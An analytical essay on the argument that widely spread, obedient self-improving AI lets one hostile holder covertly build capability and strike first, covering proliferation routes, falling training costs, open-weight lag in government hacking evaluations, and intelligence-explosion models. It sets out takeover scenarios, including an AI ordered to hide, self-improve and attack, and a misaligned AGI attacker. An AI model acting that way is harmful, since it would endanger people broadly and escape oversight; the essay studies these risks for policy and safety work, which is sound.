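# The spread of self-improving AI and robotics, and the danger from a single hostile holder

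## The argument and its terms

The proliferation argument is the claim, made in writing on AI safety, that AI that obeys its owners could still lead to catastrophe if enough owners have it. Suppose many people, companies and governments control AI that can improve itself and direct robots that build more robots. One of them may then secretly prepare an attack and strike before the others can defend themselves. On this view, a world where many powerful AI systems hold one another in check could look stable for a few years and then fail.

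Seth Herd (2024), who works on AI alignment, set out the argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an August 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Herd asked what would happen after engineers solved it, and invited readers to convince him that he was wrong. Much of the detail comes from his replies to comments on the post, in which he made some of his claims more precise and weakened others.

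### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. A firm could use such a system as a structural engineer, a tax lawyer or a biologist with no drop in quality. Definitions vary slightly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of a possible US government programme, uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. Superintelligence is further off. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it in *Superintelligence Strategy* as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

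A holder is a person, company, group or government that can direct an advanced AI system to its own ends. A thief who copies a developer's model and can run it is also a holder. A malcontent is a holder willing, for any reason, to do catastrophic harm or seize control by force. The word comes from Herd, who had in mind "teenagers and other malcontents", but here it also includes a head of government who orders a surprise attack in order to rule what is left.

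An intent-aligned AI does what its holder wants, whether the holder's aims are good or bad. If the holder orders it to drain a rival's bank account, it tries to do so. A value-aligned AI acts for the good of people in general and would presumably refuse. Usage of "intent alignment" varies. Herd noted in a comment on the forum post *Intent alignment seems incoherent* that the original definition was very broad, more or less an AI that does something people want for any reason. He uses the term for an AI that follows a person's instructions as that person intended them. In a comment on his own post *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* (2024), he complained that most people who think seriously about AGI still picture developers aiming at value alignment, which he considers close to impossible in the near term.

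Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. For instance, a model might devise a cheaper way to train models, and its successor might find an even cheaper one. One commenter pointed out that early AGI might do research and plan training runs while still depending on a large cluster of commercial chips, which a holder would struggle to assemble in secret. Herd answered that he meant self-improvement with no humans in the loop. He accepted that this delays the danger at least until robots of roughly human ability are on sale, which he expected within ten years. His definition therefore covers hardware as well as software, so it excludes a holder whose AI writes excellent code but who must still buy chips from a factory staffed by people.

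A multipolar period is a time in which several holders have comparable AI and none can dictate to the rest, for example if Washington, Beijing and two private companies each ran AGI of similar strength. A pivotal act is an action by one holder or a coalition that ends or prevents such a period by stopping all others from building comparable AI. A government might, for instance, use its AGI to sabotage every rival project and then watch for new ones. A commenter on Herd's post observed that people use the phrase both for taking permanent control of the world and for merely preventing anyone else from doing so for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. Herd at one point added that the act must be a good one, but leaving motive out of the definition is simpler, since a tyrant could perform the same act as a benevolent coalition.

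### How Herd reasons

Herd first argues that the people who run AGI projects will probably build AI that takes their orders. He writes that they like power and, by definition, like their own values somewhat better than the aggregate values of humanity. He also thinks such AI is easier to build than AI aligned with human values. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he argued that a developer who aims at obedience need not specify human values precisely and stably, and can enlist the AI to help keep it aligned as it grows more capable. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he was less confident that this would be easy but more confident that developers would try it.

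Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Herd expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which the first AGI has no overwhelming technology for disarming its rivals. Its holder would have to break into other projects' computers, sabotage them, and keep up elaborate monitoring afterwards. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. A commenter added that a pivotal act would be illegal and that the leading AI companies generally obey the law.

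If nobody acts, AGI spreads, and Herd asks how long it will be before someone orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. He does not think better network security would solve the problem, because an attacker could work outside the shared network. The AI would set up self-replicating production in secret, use the output to make itself more capable, and continue until it had an attack that would work.

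Herd compares the holders' situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would prefer general peace to general war. Over many rounds, fear of retaliation can keep the players peaceful, but a single round leaves no time for retaliation. One reader objected that nearly all real-world contests have many rounds. Herd granted that the comparison was imperfect but maintained that a holder who strikes first with AGI could be reasonably certain to survive and prosper, which has not been true of any nuclear power.

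The comparison also fits some holders better than others. A holder who prefers shared peace to sole rule gains nothing by attacking peaceful neighbours, and would strike only from fear that a neighbour was about to attack. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. In the comments, Herd increasingly stresses this difference in character. He argues that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the holder who moves first, and who then controls the future, tends to be the worst one.

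Another reader asked what keeps the present world safe, given that nuclear and biological weapons already favour the attacker. Herd answered that AGI differs from those weapons because it may allow victory without mutual destruction and may spread far more widely. He wrote that the situation people see as stable will last only a few years, until self-improving AGI and robotics are widespread and "any malcontent can produce offensive capabilities we can't yet imagine".

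The discussion changed Herd's forecast. He found none of the readers' proposed remedies workable, but he concluded that a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments might avoid catastrophe for a time. He thought they could not do so indefinitely without methods of coordination that nobody has yet devised. He still expects the catastrophe if nobody stops the spread, but he came to believe that the danger would be so obvious to the first groups in control of AGI that they would probably attempt a pivotal act before fully self-improving AGI spread, even at some risk.

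### The six premises

Later writers and commenters dispute different parts of this, so it helps to number the parts.

1. AI follows its holder's orders.
2. No early holder stops the others from building comparable AI.
3. The number of holders grows.
4. A holder can improve its AI and build up production without outside help and without anyone noticing.
5. At least one holder is a malcontent.
6. Attack beats defence somewhere, and the first to strike probably wins.

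The first comment under Herd's post alleged that premises 2 and 6 contradict each other. If the first attack wins, it is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts cannot be so difficult. If they are too difficult, an attacker who wins a battle still cannot prevent someone else from building a new AI and displacing the winner. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, which is why scrupulous holders may put it off until a ruthless one goes ahead. His reply makes premise 2 a claim about what early holders will be willing to do, and when, rather than about what their AI could do. The two premises are then consistent, but premise 2 now rests on a guess about the psychology of a few leaders.

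### What the catastrophe needs and what the timing needs

A catastrophe of this kind can happen only if some of the premises are true. Premise 1 is necessary because a malcontent whose AI refuses the order has no weapon. (A commenter observed that in political debate people call value-aligned AI "AI that resists malicious use".) Premise 2 is necessary because after a successful pivotal act the winner is the only one left to fear. There must also be an attacker (premise 5) and an attack that gets through (the first half of premise 6).

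The second half of premise 6, that the first to strike probably wins, matters because the prospect of victory tempts people who would like to rule but would never choose ruin. There are presumably more of these people than malcontents who do not care about surviving and so have no need to win.

Premise 3 mostly affects how soon a disaster happens. Two or three holders are enough for one if any of them is a malcontent, and even a small group whose leaders are decent today will have other leaders later. This fits Herd's view that a handful of holders could last for a time but not forever. Growth in the number of holders brings the date forward and also supports premise 5. It would be very surprising if none of a million holders were a malcontent, but with only three, the case for premise 5 has to rest on what is known about those three.

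Premise 4 is not strictly necessary either. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes a route to mass harm without hidden factories: even human-level assistance could allow non-state actors to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems capable of giving that help will become cheaper. Eli Tyre's analysis, which Herd quotes in a footnote, also requires less than premise 4. It requires that conflict between powerful AI systems settles on some technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly. Premise 4 adds the possibility that a small holder overtakes large ones. If production doubles repeatedly out of sight, the size of the initial stake matters much less than who began first, and an attack may come soon.

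The estimate of "a few years" therefore depends on how fast holders multiply, how soon self-improvement and robotic production can run without people, and how quickly a malcontent can turn them into an attack that defenders have not prepared for. If any of these is slow, the predicted date moves back, perhaps by decades, but the delay does not refute the case for an eventual catastrophe.

### Disobedient AI and power-hungry leaders

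In Herd's scenario, the AI works as intended and the attacker is a person, whereas in the more familiar account of AI catastrophe, the AI itself disobeys. Herd cites an essay by Steve Byrnes on defending the world against out-of-control AGI, which reaches similar conclusions about the need for early action but has a misaligned system as the attacker.

Reducing one of the two dangers can make the other worse. One reader suggested that anybody clever enough to build such an AI would see that a machine ready to deceive and kill billions would not spare its maker. Herd replied that he would be relieved if ordering an AGI to improve itself were suicidal, since that would give would-be conquerors a reason to hold off. They would lose that reason if the AGI reliably obeyed them. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment would not sufficiently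 lower existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, and might even raise it. It argues that AI should instead follow values that a society has chosen democratically.

A different argument starts from one project pulling far ahead of the rest, so the danger is that too few hold the technology, rather than too many as in Herd's argument. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the leader in AGI could become a de facto world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to do so, because its home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over.

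Other writers make much the same distinction. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways for a free society to fail. The state can become a despotic Leviathan that uses AI surveillance, or an absent Leviathan that loses its legitimacy as AGI empowers groups outside the state. Hendrycks and colleagues treat conflict between great powers separately from the spread of capable AI to rogue actors.

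The two scenarios can end the same way, since a malcontent who strikes first and wins becomes the sole ruler. The danger comes from a different source in each, and a measure against one may make the other more likely, because keeping AGI in few hands is also how a single leader would come to dominate. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Herd wrote that government control has dramatic advantages and disadvantages for alignment work. When a reader of the 2024 post remarked that rule by one unchecked power has historically gone badly for everyone else, Herd called it an excellent point.

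## How AI capability spreads

Herd's argument requires the number of holders to grow (premise 3), which writers on AI policy call proliferation. An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, known as weights or parameters, that the developer's computers adjusted during training. Training a model is expensive, but copying the file is nearly free. Anyone who gets the file and has enough chips can run the model, so a new holder may not have to build anything.

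### Five routes to a capable model

Some developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2 or DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users get the complete working model and can train it further for any purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers often withhold the training data and code, so users cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Licences may forbid some uses, but developers can rarely enforce them. The paper cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

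A thief gets the same kind of file, and possibly a better one, because the most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Someone who copied a company's newest model would have it without delay. Felix Choussat's *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes a mild case from 2023. Meta meant to license its LLaMA model only to verified researchers, but within a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

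A third route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The recipient needs a starting model, chips and engineers, and gets a model that imitates the stronger one on the kinds of questions the stronger one was asked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people credit distillation for the rapid gains of Chinese AI companies, though several of those companies dispute this.

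Reproducing a model independently takes longer than obtaining a copy, but a group that trains its own from the start has the staff and methods to produce the next model as well as the weights of this one. This can happen without anyone selling, publishing or losing anything, although published research makes it easier.

Finally, a customer can rent access. The customer sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers, but never receives the weights. Most people use closed models this way, and it can make a capability available to millions of users very quickly.

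The developer can withdraw rented access to a model because the model runs on machines that the developer controls. It can read requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer or switch the model off. A downloaded model runs on the user's machines without contacting the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes the loss of these controls as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can copy the weights and pass them on, and they can often undo the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. A developer that notices a malcontent renting its model can therefore end that person's access, but a malcontent who has downloaded the weights remains a holder.

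### Cheaper training helps rich and poor developers alike

The cost of reproducing an AI capability has been falling for years. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) examine who benefits from this. In their account, a sum of money *i* buys *h*(*i*) computing operations for a model, known as compute, and the function *a* converts that compute into performance, so performance is *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Better chips improve *h*, and better training methods improve *a*.

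Either kind of improvement lowers the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a fixed sum of money buys, for the richest developers as much as for anyone else (the performance effect). In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of a large investor who is first to reach a dangerous capability and has reached a more dangerous one by the time a smaller company reaches the first.

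Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the leader spends *L* on training while a follower spends *F*. The follower reaches the leader's present level after ln(*L*/*F*) / ln(*g*) years. If the leader spends a hundred times as much, that takes 4.2 years when *g* is 3 and 2.6 years when *g* is 6. The delay stays the same from year to year, so falling costs let the follower eventually reach every level the leader reaches, but never catch up.

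This assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. But Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, both of which lengthen the wait. Ceilings on performance shorten it. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now hardly improves them. If some dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the leaders will reach it and the rest will catch up.

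### A fixed level of capability, or a lead

The danger of the access effect depends on the kind of harm. Some harms may need only a fixed level of capability. If an AI can give expert help with a weapon to a malcontent, and there is no good defence against that weapon, it hardly matters that a laboratory elsewhere has a more capable AI. Heim and Pilz name biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour the attacker. They add that some specialised biological models may need little computing power to train. If so, the price of training them was never much of a barrier.

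Other harms require more capable AI than the defenders have. To break into a computer network, for example, an attacker has to find a flaw that the defenders have missed, and defenders with better AI may have already found it. Cheaper training does not help this attacker much, because it helps the defenders too.

The two versions of the proliferation argument differ in the capability an attacker needs. *AI and Cheap Weapons* is about harms that require a fixed level of capability. If such harms exist, falling costs will eventually put them within reach of very many people. Herd's malcontent has to defeat holders with AI of their own, so he seems to need a lead over them, which falling costs alone would not provide.

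### What a falling price does in four years

Suppose a dangerous capability costs 1 billion dollars to train today. The table gives the price later on at three rates of decline.

| Fall in cost each year | Price after two years | Price after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $111 million | $12 million |
| 6-fold | $28 million | $0.8 million |
| 16-fold | $3.9 million | $15,000 |

At the slowest rate, a well-funded start-up could afford the capability after four years; at the fastest, someone with modest savings could.

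The best-supported estimate is that the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls about threefold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to sort photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, which together would cut costs about 3.6-fold a year.

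Comparing particular models gives faster rates, and the results vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data include estimates of the computing that went into each model. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the computing, which implies that the computing needed for a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. But Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, came close to the score of GPT-4's June 2023 version with about a fiftieth of the computing, only 15 months after GPT-4 first appeared. That implies a fall of roughly 20-fold a year, not counting savings from cheaper chips. Sixfold and sixteenfold a year both fall within the range obtained by starting from GPT-4 alone.

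The error ranges are large. The figure for GPT-4's computing is an outside estimate, and the uncertainty intervals for the Gemma and GPT-4 scores overlap (116 to 122 against 119 to 126). Even for image recognition, a simple, fixed task, two studies cited by Pilz and colleagues imply different rates of improvement in method. One implies about 1.7-fold a year between 2012 and 2019. The other, in which different researchers extended the analysis to 2022, implies 2.5-fold a year.

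These lines become unreliable when extended very far. Choussat's forecast assumes that better chips can contribute at most about a 250-fold improvement and better methods at most about 10,000-fold. Improving sixteenfold a year for four years gives a 65,536-fold improvement. If chips doubled in value every two years, they would supply a factor of 4, and methods would have to supply a factor of about 16,000, which exceeds his limit. The $15,000 figure in the table is therefore better read as a warning about extrapolating exponential growth than as a forecast.

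The prices also cover only the final training run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which do not become 16 times cheaper every year. When a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, its price also excludes the cost of developing the large model. That cost might not matter to a hostile actor, as long as the large model remains available.

### How far behind the open models are

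The lag is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes available to a wider group. Researchers mostly measure it for open-weight models, whose release dates and test scores are public.

Epoch AI's general estimate, published in May 2026, is that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because the open model had to score higher in only 5% of the estimates made from resampled results. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher raises the average lag to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

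Epoch gives two reasons to think its figure of four months is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong that compares private and public tests, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it about eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

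The best evidence on how quickly a particular dangerous skill spreads comes from AISI's July 2026 study of hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded novices to tasks for experts. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

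AISI warns that its results cover only hacking and do not show the lag in other skills. It also doubts that they predict what comes next, because some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded had just come from two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Its doubts were reasonable. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76%. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

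The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the shortfall. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, and a model distilled from them cannot copy answers they refuse to give.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one attempt out of ten. For harms that occur only past a fixed threshold, this matters more than its average performance. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path to the goal, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against well-protected targets. But an attacker with many weak targets to choose from can still succeed when nine attempts in ten fail.

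Later measurements of the lag between open-weight and closed models vary. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind closed models on an Epoch index of hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days it took open models to reach earlier frontier scores. By that measure, on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Tom's Hardware reported that the lag of Chinese models might grow to nine months as the United States tightens its rules on renting chips and American companies get better at blocking distillation.

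Tom's Hardware also reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a widely used index, compared with 65 for the leading closed model. This can be consistent with Raschka's figure of 93 days, because when the frontier is moving quickly, a model can be only a few months behind and still score much lower. The delay matters to someone waiting for a fixed capability, but someone who needs to beat the leader has to close the gap in scores.

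The trend in the lag is less certain than its rough size. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every test belongs to a particular era of AI, so a single set of tests cannot measure the gap across several years. Özcan and colleagues report that Epoch put the lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. Current figures are lower, but the tests have changed as well as the models.

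The measured lags are also too short to be explained by falling computing requirements alone. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5 to within Epoch's margin of error less than six months after GPT-5 appeared. It used about a tenth of the computing, by an estimate that Epoch acknowledges is speculative. If independent reproduction alone explained this, the computing needed for a given level of capability would have to fall more than a hundredfold a year. More likely, distillation, published research and tuning to public tests all helped. A lag of a few months therefore depends on followers being able to imitate the leaders, and it could lengthen if the leaders became more secretive.

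### Choussat's argument for proliferation by default

Choussat expects dangerous AI to spread widely unless governments intervene heavily. He expects it to follow the path of cryptography rather than nuclear weapons. Until the 1970s, serious work on codes required expensive machines, and the American government could largely control who did it. Academic researchers then rediscovered and published methods that governments had developed in secret. Personal computers became powerful enough to run these methods, and by about 2000 government control had collapsed. Choussat thinks this turned out well because cryptography mostly protects people, but he fears that AI, which can help design weapons, will spread in the same way.

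The first half of his case concerns the price of training. He uses Barnett and Besiroglu's estimate that about 10^35 computing operations, several billion times what went into GPT-4, would be enough to train an AI whose scientific papers a reader could not tell from a human expert's. With a dollar buying about three times as much effective computing each year, he calculates that a leading company could afford the training run by the early 2030s, and that the price would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade. He considers 10^35 an upper bound because human scientists learn from far less material, and a better training method would bring the dates forward.

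AI capability also spreads through theft. A model is valuable and easy to copy, and nobody can recall it once it has leaked. As training gets cheaper, thieves have more places to steal from. Choussat imagines a law-abiding start-up in 2035 that spends $110 million on an AI biologist but cannot protect it the way a government would. Thieves copy the model and sell it, and eventually a buyer posts it publicly.

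The two halves of the argument are stronger together. Even if a government guarded a few giant laboratories perfectly, it would still face new developers every year, and even if it could stop all new training, it would still have to keep the existing files from leaking. There is also good evidence that old capabilities get cheaper, but the evidence for the dates is much weaker. The dates depend on the same sort of extrapolation as the table above, carried over more than a decade, and on the assumption that writing a convincing paper shows the practical skill needed for a weapon.

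Herd, who largely agrees with Choussat, objected that Choussat had left out what AGI itself could do to limit proliferation, such as improving security or carrying out a pivotal act. Choussat accepted this, but replied that a pivotal act would be a huge government intervention, and that by "default" he had meant what happens without one. His argument therefore assumes premise 2.

He expects a delay, because the richest developers will probably discover a dangerous capability while it is still too expensive for others. Governments could act during this time, which Heim and Pilz call the critical period and expect to be short. Choussat notes that leading companies have almost stopped publishing their best methods, which should lengthen the period somewhat, until other researchers discover the same methods independently.

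### What slows the spread

Having the weights is less useful without the chips to run them. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. At one byte per parameter, it fills about 3 terabytes, the memory of nearly a hundred of the best consumer graphics cards. Most individuals would have to rent machines, and the rental companies could notice. This obstacle doesn't apply to small models. Gemma 2 9B, which nearly matched GPT-4's score, has about 9 billion parameters and runs on a single card. The need for chips is a real barrier to using frontier capabilities in the year they appear, but may be a minor one a year or two later.

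Heim and Pilz point out that a large investor can also run more copies of a model than a small one, and run them faster. But running a single copy is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models of similar ability. At the GLM price, a million dollars would pay for more than 20,000 attempts. That is plenty for harassing weak targets, but a million dollars is not much for a research programme meant to overtake companies that spend billions. The cost of running AI therefore protects better against a malcontent who needs to get ahead of those companies than against one who needs only a fixed capability.

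The need for skilled staff is another constraint. Pilz and colleagues stress that training a large model is difficult engineering work, and that money for chips does not guarantee a good result. This limits independent reproduction and, to a lesser degree, distillation. Someone who downloads or steals a finished model avoids most of this difficulty, and AI that could do the engineers' work would remove much of what remains.

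In the near term, the spread of AI capability may depend most on whether companies keep publishing model weights. Open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models because a handful of firms, most of them Chinese, choose to publish weights, and those firms could stop. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba also offers some of its recent Qwen models only through its own service.

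Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On Moonshot's own test of hacking ability, which nobody has independently verified, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions. It still scored higher than its predecessor, so the precautions reduced the increase in openly available hacking skill but didn't prevent it.

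If the remaining developers stopped publishing, the lag at the frontier would start to grow by a month every month, except where others stole or reproduced the newer work. As many people could still run today's open models, because they already have the files. Premise 3 would then hold for older capabilities but might fail for the newest ones, including AGI if its developers kept it closed.

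## Whether many holders could run self-improving AI

Someone who downloads or steals a capable model gets only its current abilities. Premise 4 also requires that the holder can turn it into a much better model without outside help and without anyone noticing. Better AI comes from better software or from more and better chips. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools. Software is easier to improve in secret because it needs no factories.

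### Assistance, delegation and self-sustaining acceleration

People use "self-improvement" to mean at least three things. The mildest is assistance, in which AI writes code or summarises papers for human researchers. The second is delegation, in which people choose the research question and judge the answer, and AI does most of the work in between. The third, self-sustaining acceleration, is a much stronger condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a state in which AI is enough to make progress in AI speed up, even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

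Writers often assume that automating AI research would cause this acceleration. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In principle, progress could also start to accelerate before automation is complete, since their definition holds the number of human researchers constant but allows some to remain. Herd's malcontent needs both acceleration and full automation, with no humans involved.

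Delegation mostly helps holders who already have good researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an upper limit on research capacity of *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)), which applies when *σ* is below 1, no matter how much computing the holder adds. Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *α* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another.

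If AI can do 90% of the tasks and *σ* is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the human staff. A group with five researchers can then reach the capacity of at most 500, while a company with a thousand can reach 100,000. At 99% the multiplier rises to 10,000, but the small group's ceiling is still 1/200 of the company's. The ceiling disappears only when AI can do every task, so until then a malcontent cannot make up for a lack of skilled colleagues by renting more chips.

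### The condition for acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what happens after AI can do all AI research. They assume that the hardware stays fixed and only the software improves. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or the same number of better ones, and these find further improvements. But the easy improvements are found first, so later ones are harder to find.

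The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work ever done in the field) doubles. For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the workforce, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

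If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. At *r* = 1.25, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.8, each takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows.

Eth and Davidson suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes a month. With *r* = 1.25, software would become 64 times as efficient in about four and a half months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency within eight months. Physical limits would stop this growth, but nobody knows how far away they are. With *r* = 0.8, the same 64-fold gain takes just under ten months. So even an acceleration that doesn't sustain itself could change a great deal in its first year.

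Most of Forethought's estimates of *r* are above 1. The one it considers most relevant comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition and has a central value of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in four other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

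These numbers are weak evidence about a future AI workforce. In the image-recognition estimate, Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers. The computing power available to those researchers was also growing, so the estimate probably attributes to researchers some progress that came from more computing. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experts disagree so much because all the empirical work so far rests on flawed data and models. Values above and below 1 both seem plausible.

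### Why chips matter more to small holders

In Forethought's model, the number of chips determines the size of the AI workforce. Anyone with enough computing power to train a leading model can then use the same chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. Because the workforce would be so large, Forethought expects software to double in a month or two after automation, instead of about every six months.

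A holder with a hundredth of the leader's chips has a hundredth of the AI workforce. If research speed rose in proportion to the workforce and the leader's first doubling took a month, the small holder's would take a hundred months, or more than eight years. The actual delay would be shorter, because a huge workforce duplicates some effort. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a parameter for these diminishing returns to parallel labour. If research speed rose only with the square root of the workforce, the small holder would need ten months for its first doubling and would still fall further behind every month.

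AI researchers also need chips for experiments. A training method that looks excellent on paper may fail, and often the only way to find out is to train a model with it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more research labour can make up for fewer experiments. In their baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. Their second model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier and shows almost no substitution. In that case, a million extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips to test their ideas.

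The data do not yet show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their measures of computing and wages are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. Forethought responds to the objection that better algorithms also let experiments run with less computing power, so the bottleneck should ease as research advances. This may well be enough to keep a leading company's progress accelerating, but it does not help a small holder catch up, because the leader's experiments also need less computing power.

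If experiments matter, a small holder is in a poor position. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. A malcontent with a downloaded model has the product of those experiments but could run few more.

New methods may also be less useful to a small holder who discovers or steals them than to a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who estimate that better methods reduced the computing needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. They illustrate the implications with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing,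 and capability stays at *T*². A holder with a hundredth of the compute would then be limited to a ten-thousandth of the capability.

The real penalty is presumably much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that methods may work best at large scale only because their inventors kept getting more chips and had no reason to look for others. A holder with few chips would have a reason to look, and might find methods that large companies never sought.

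Anyone working in secret would also find it harder to raise money. AI companies can sell access to a better model, or use it to attract investors, and buy more chips with the money. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop could help sustain an acceleration that software alone would not. A malcontent who hides the improved AI cannot openly sell access to it, so they miss most of this income.

### How close AI research came to sustaining itself in 2026

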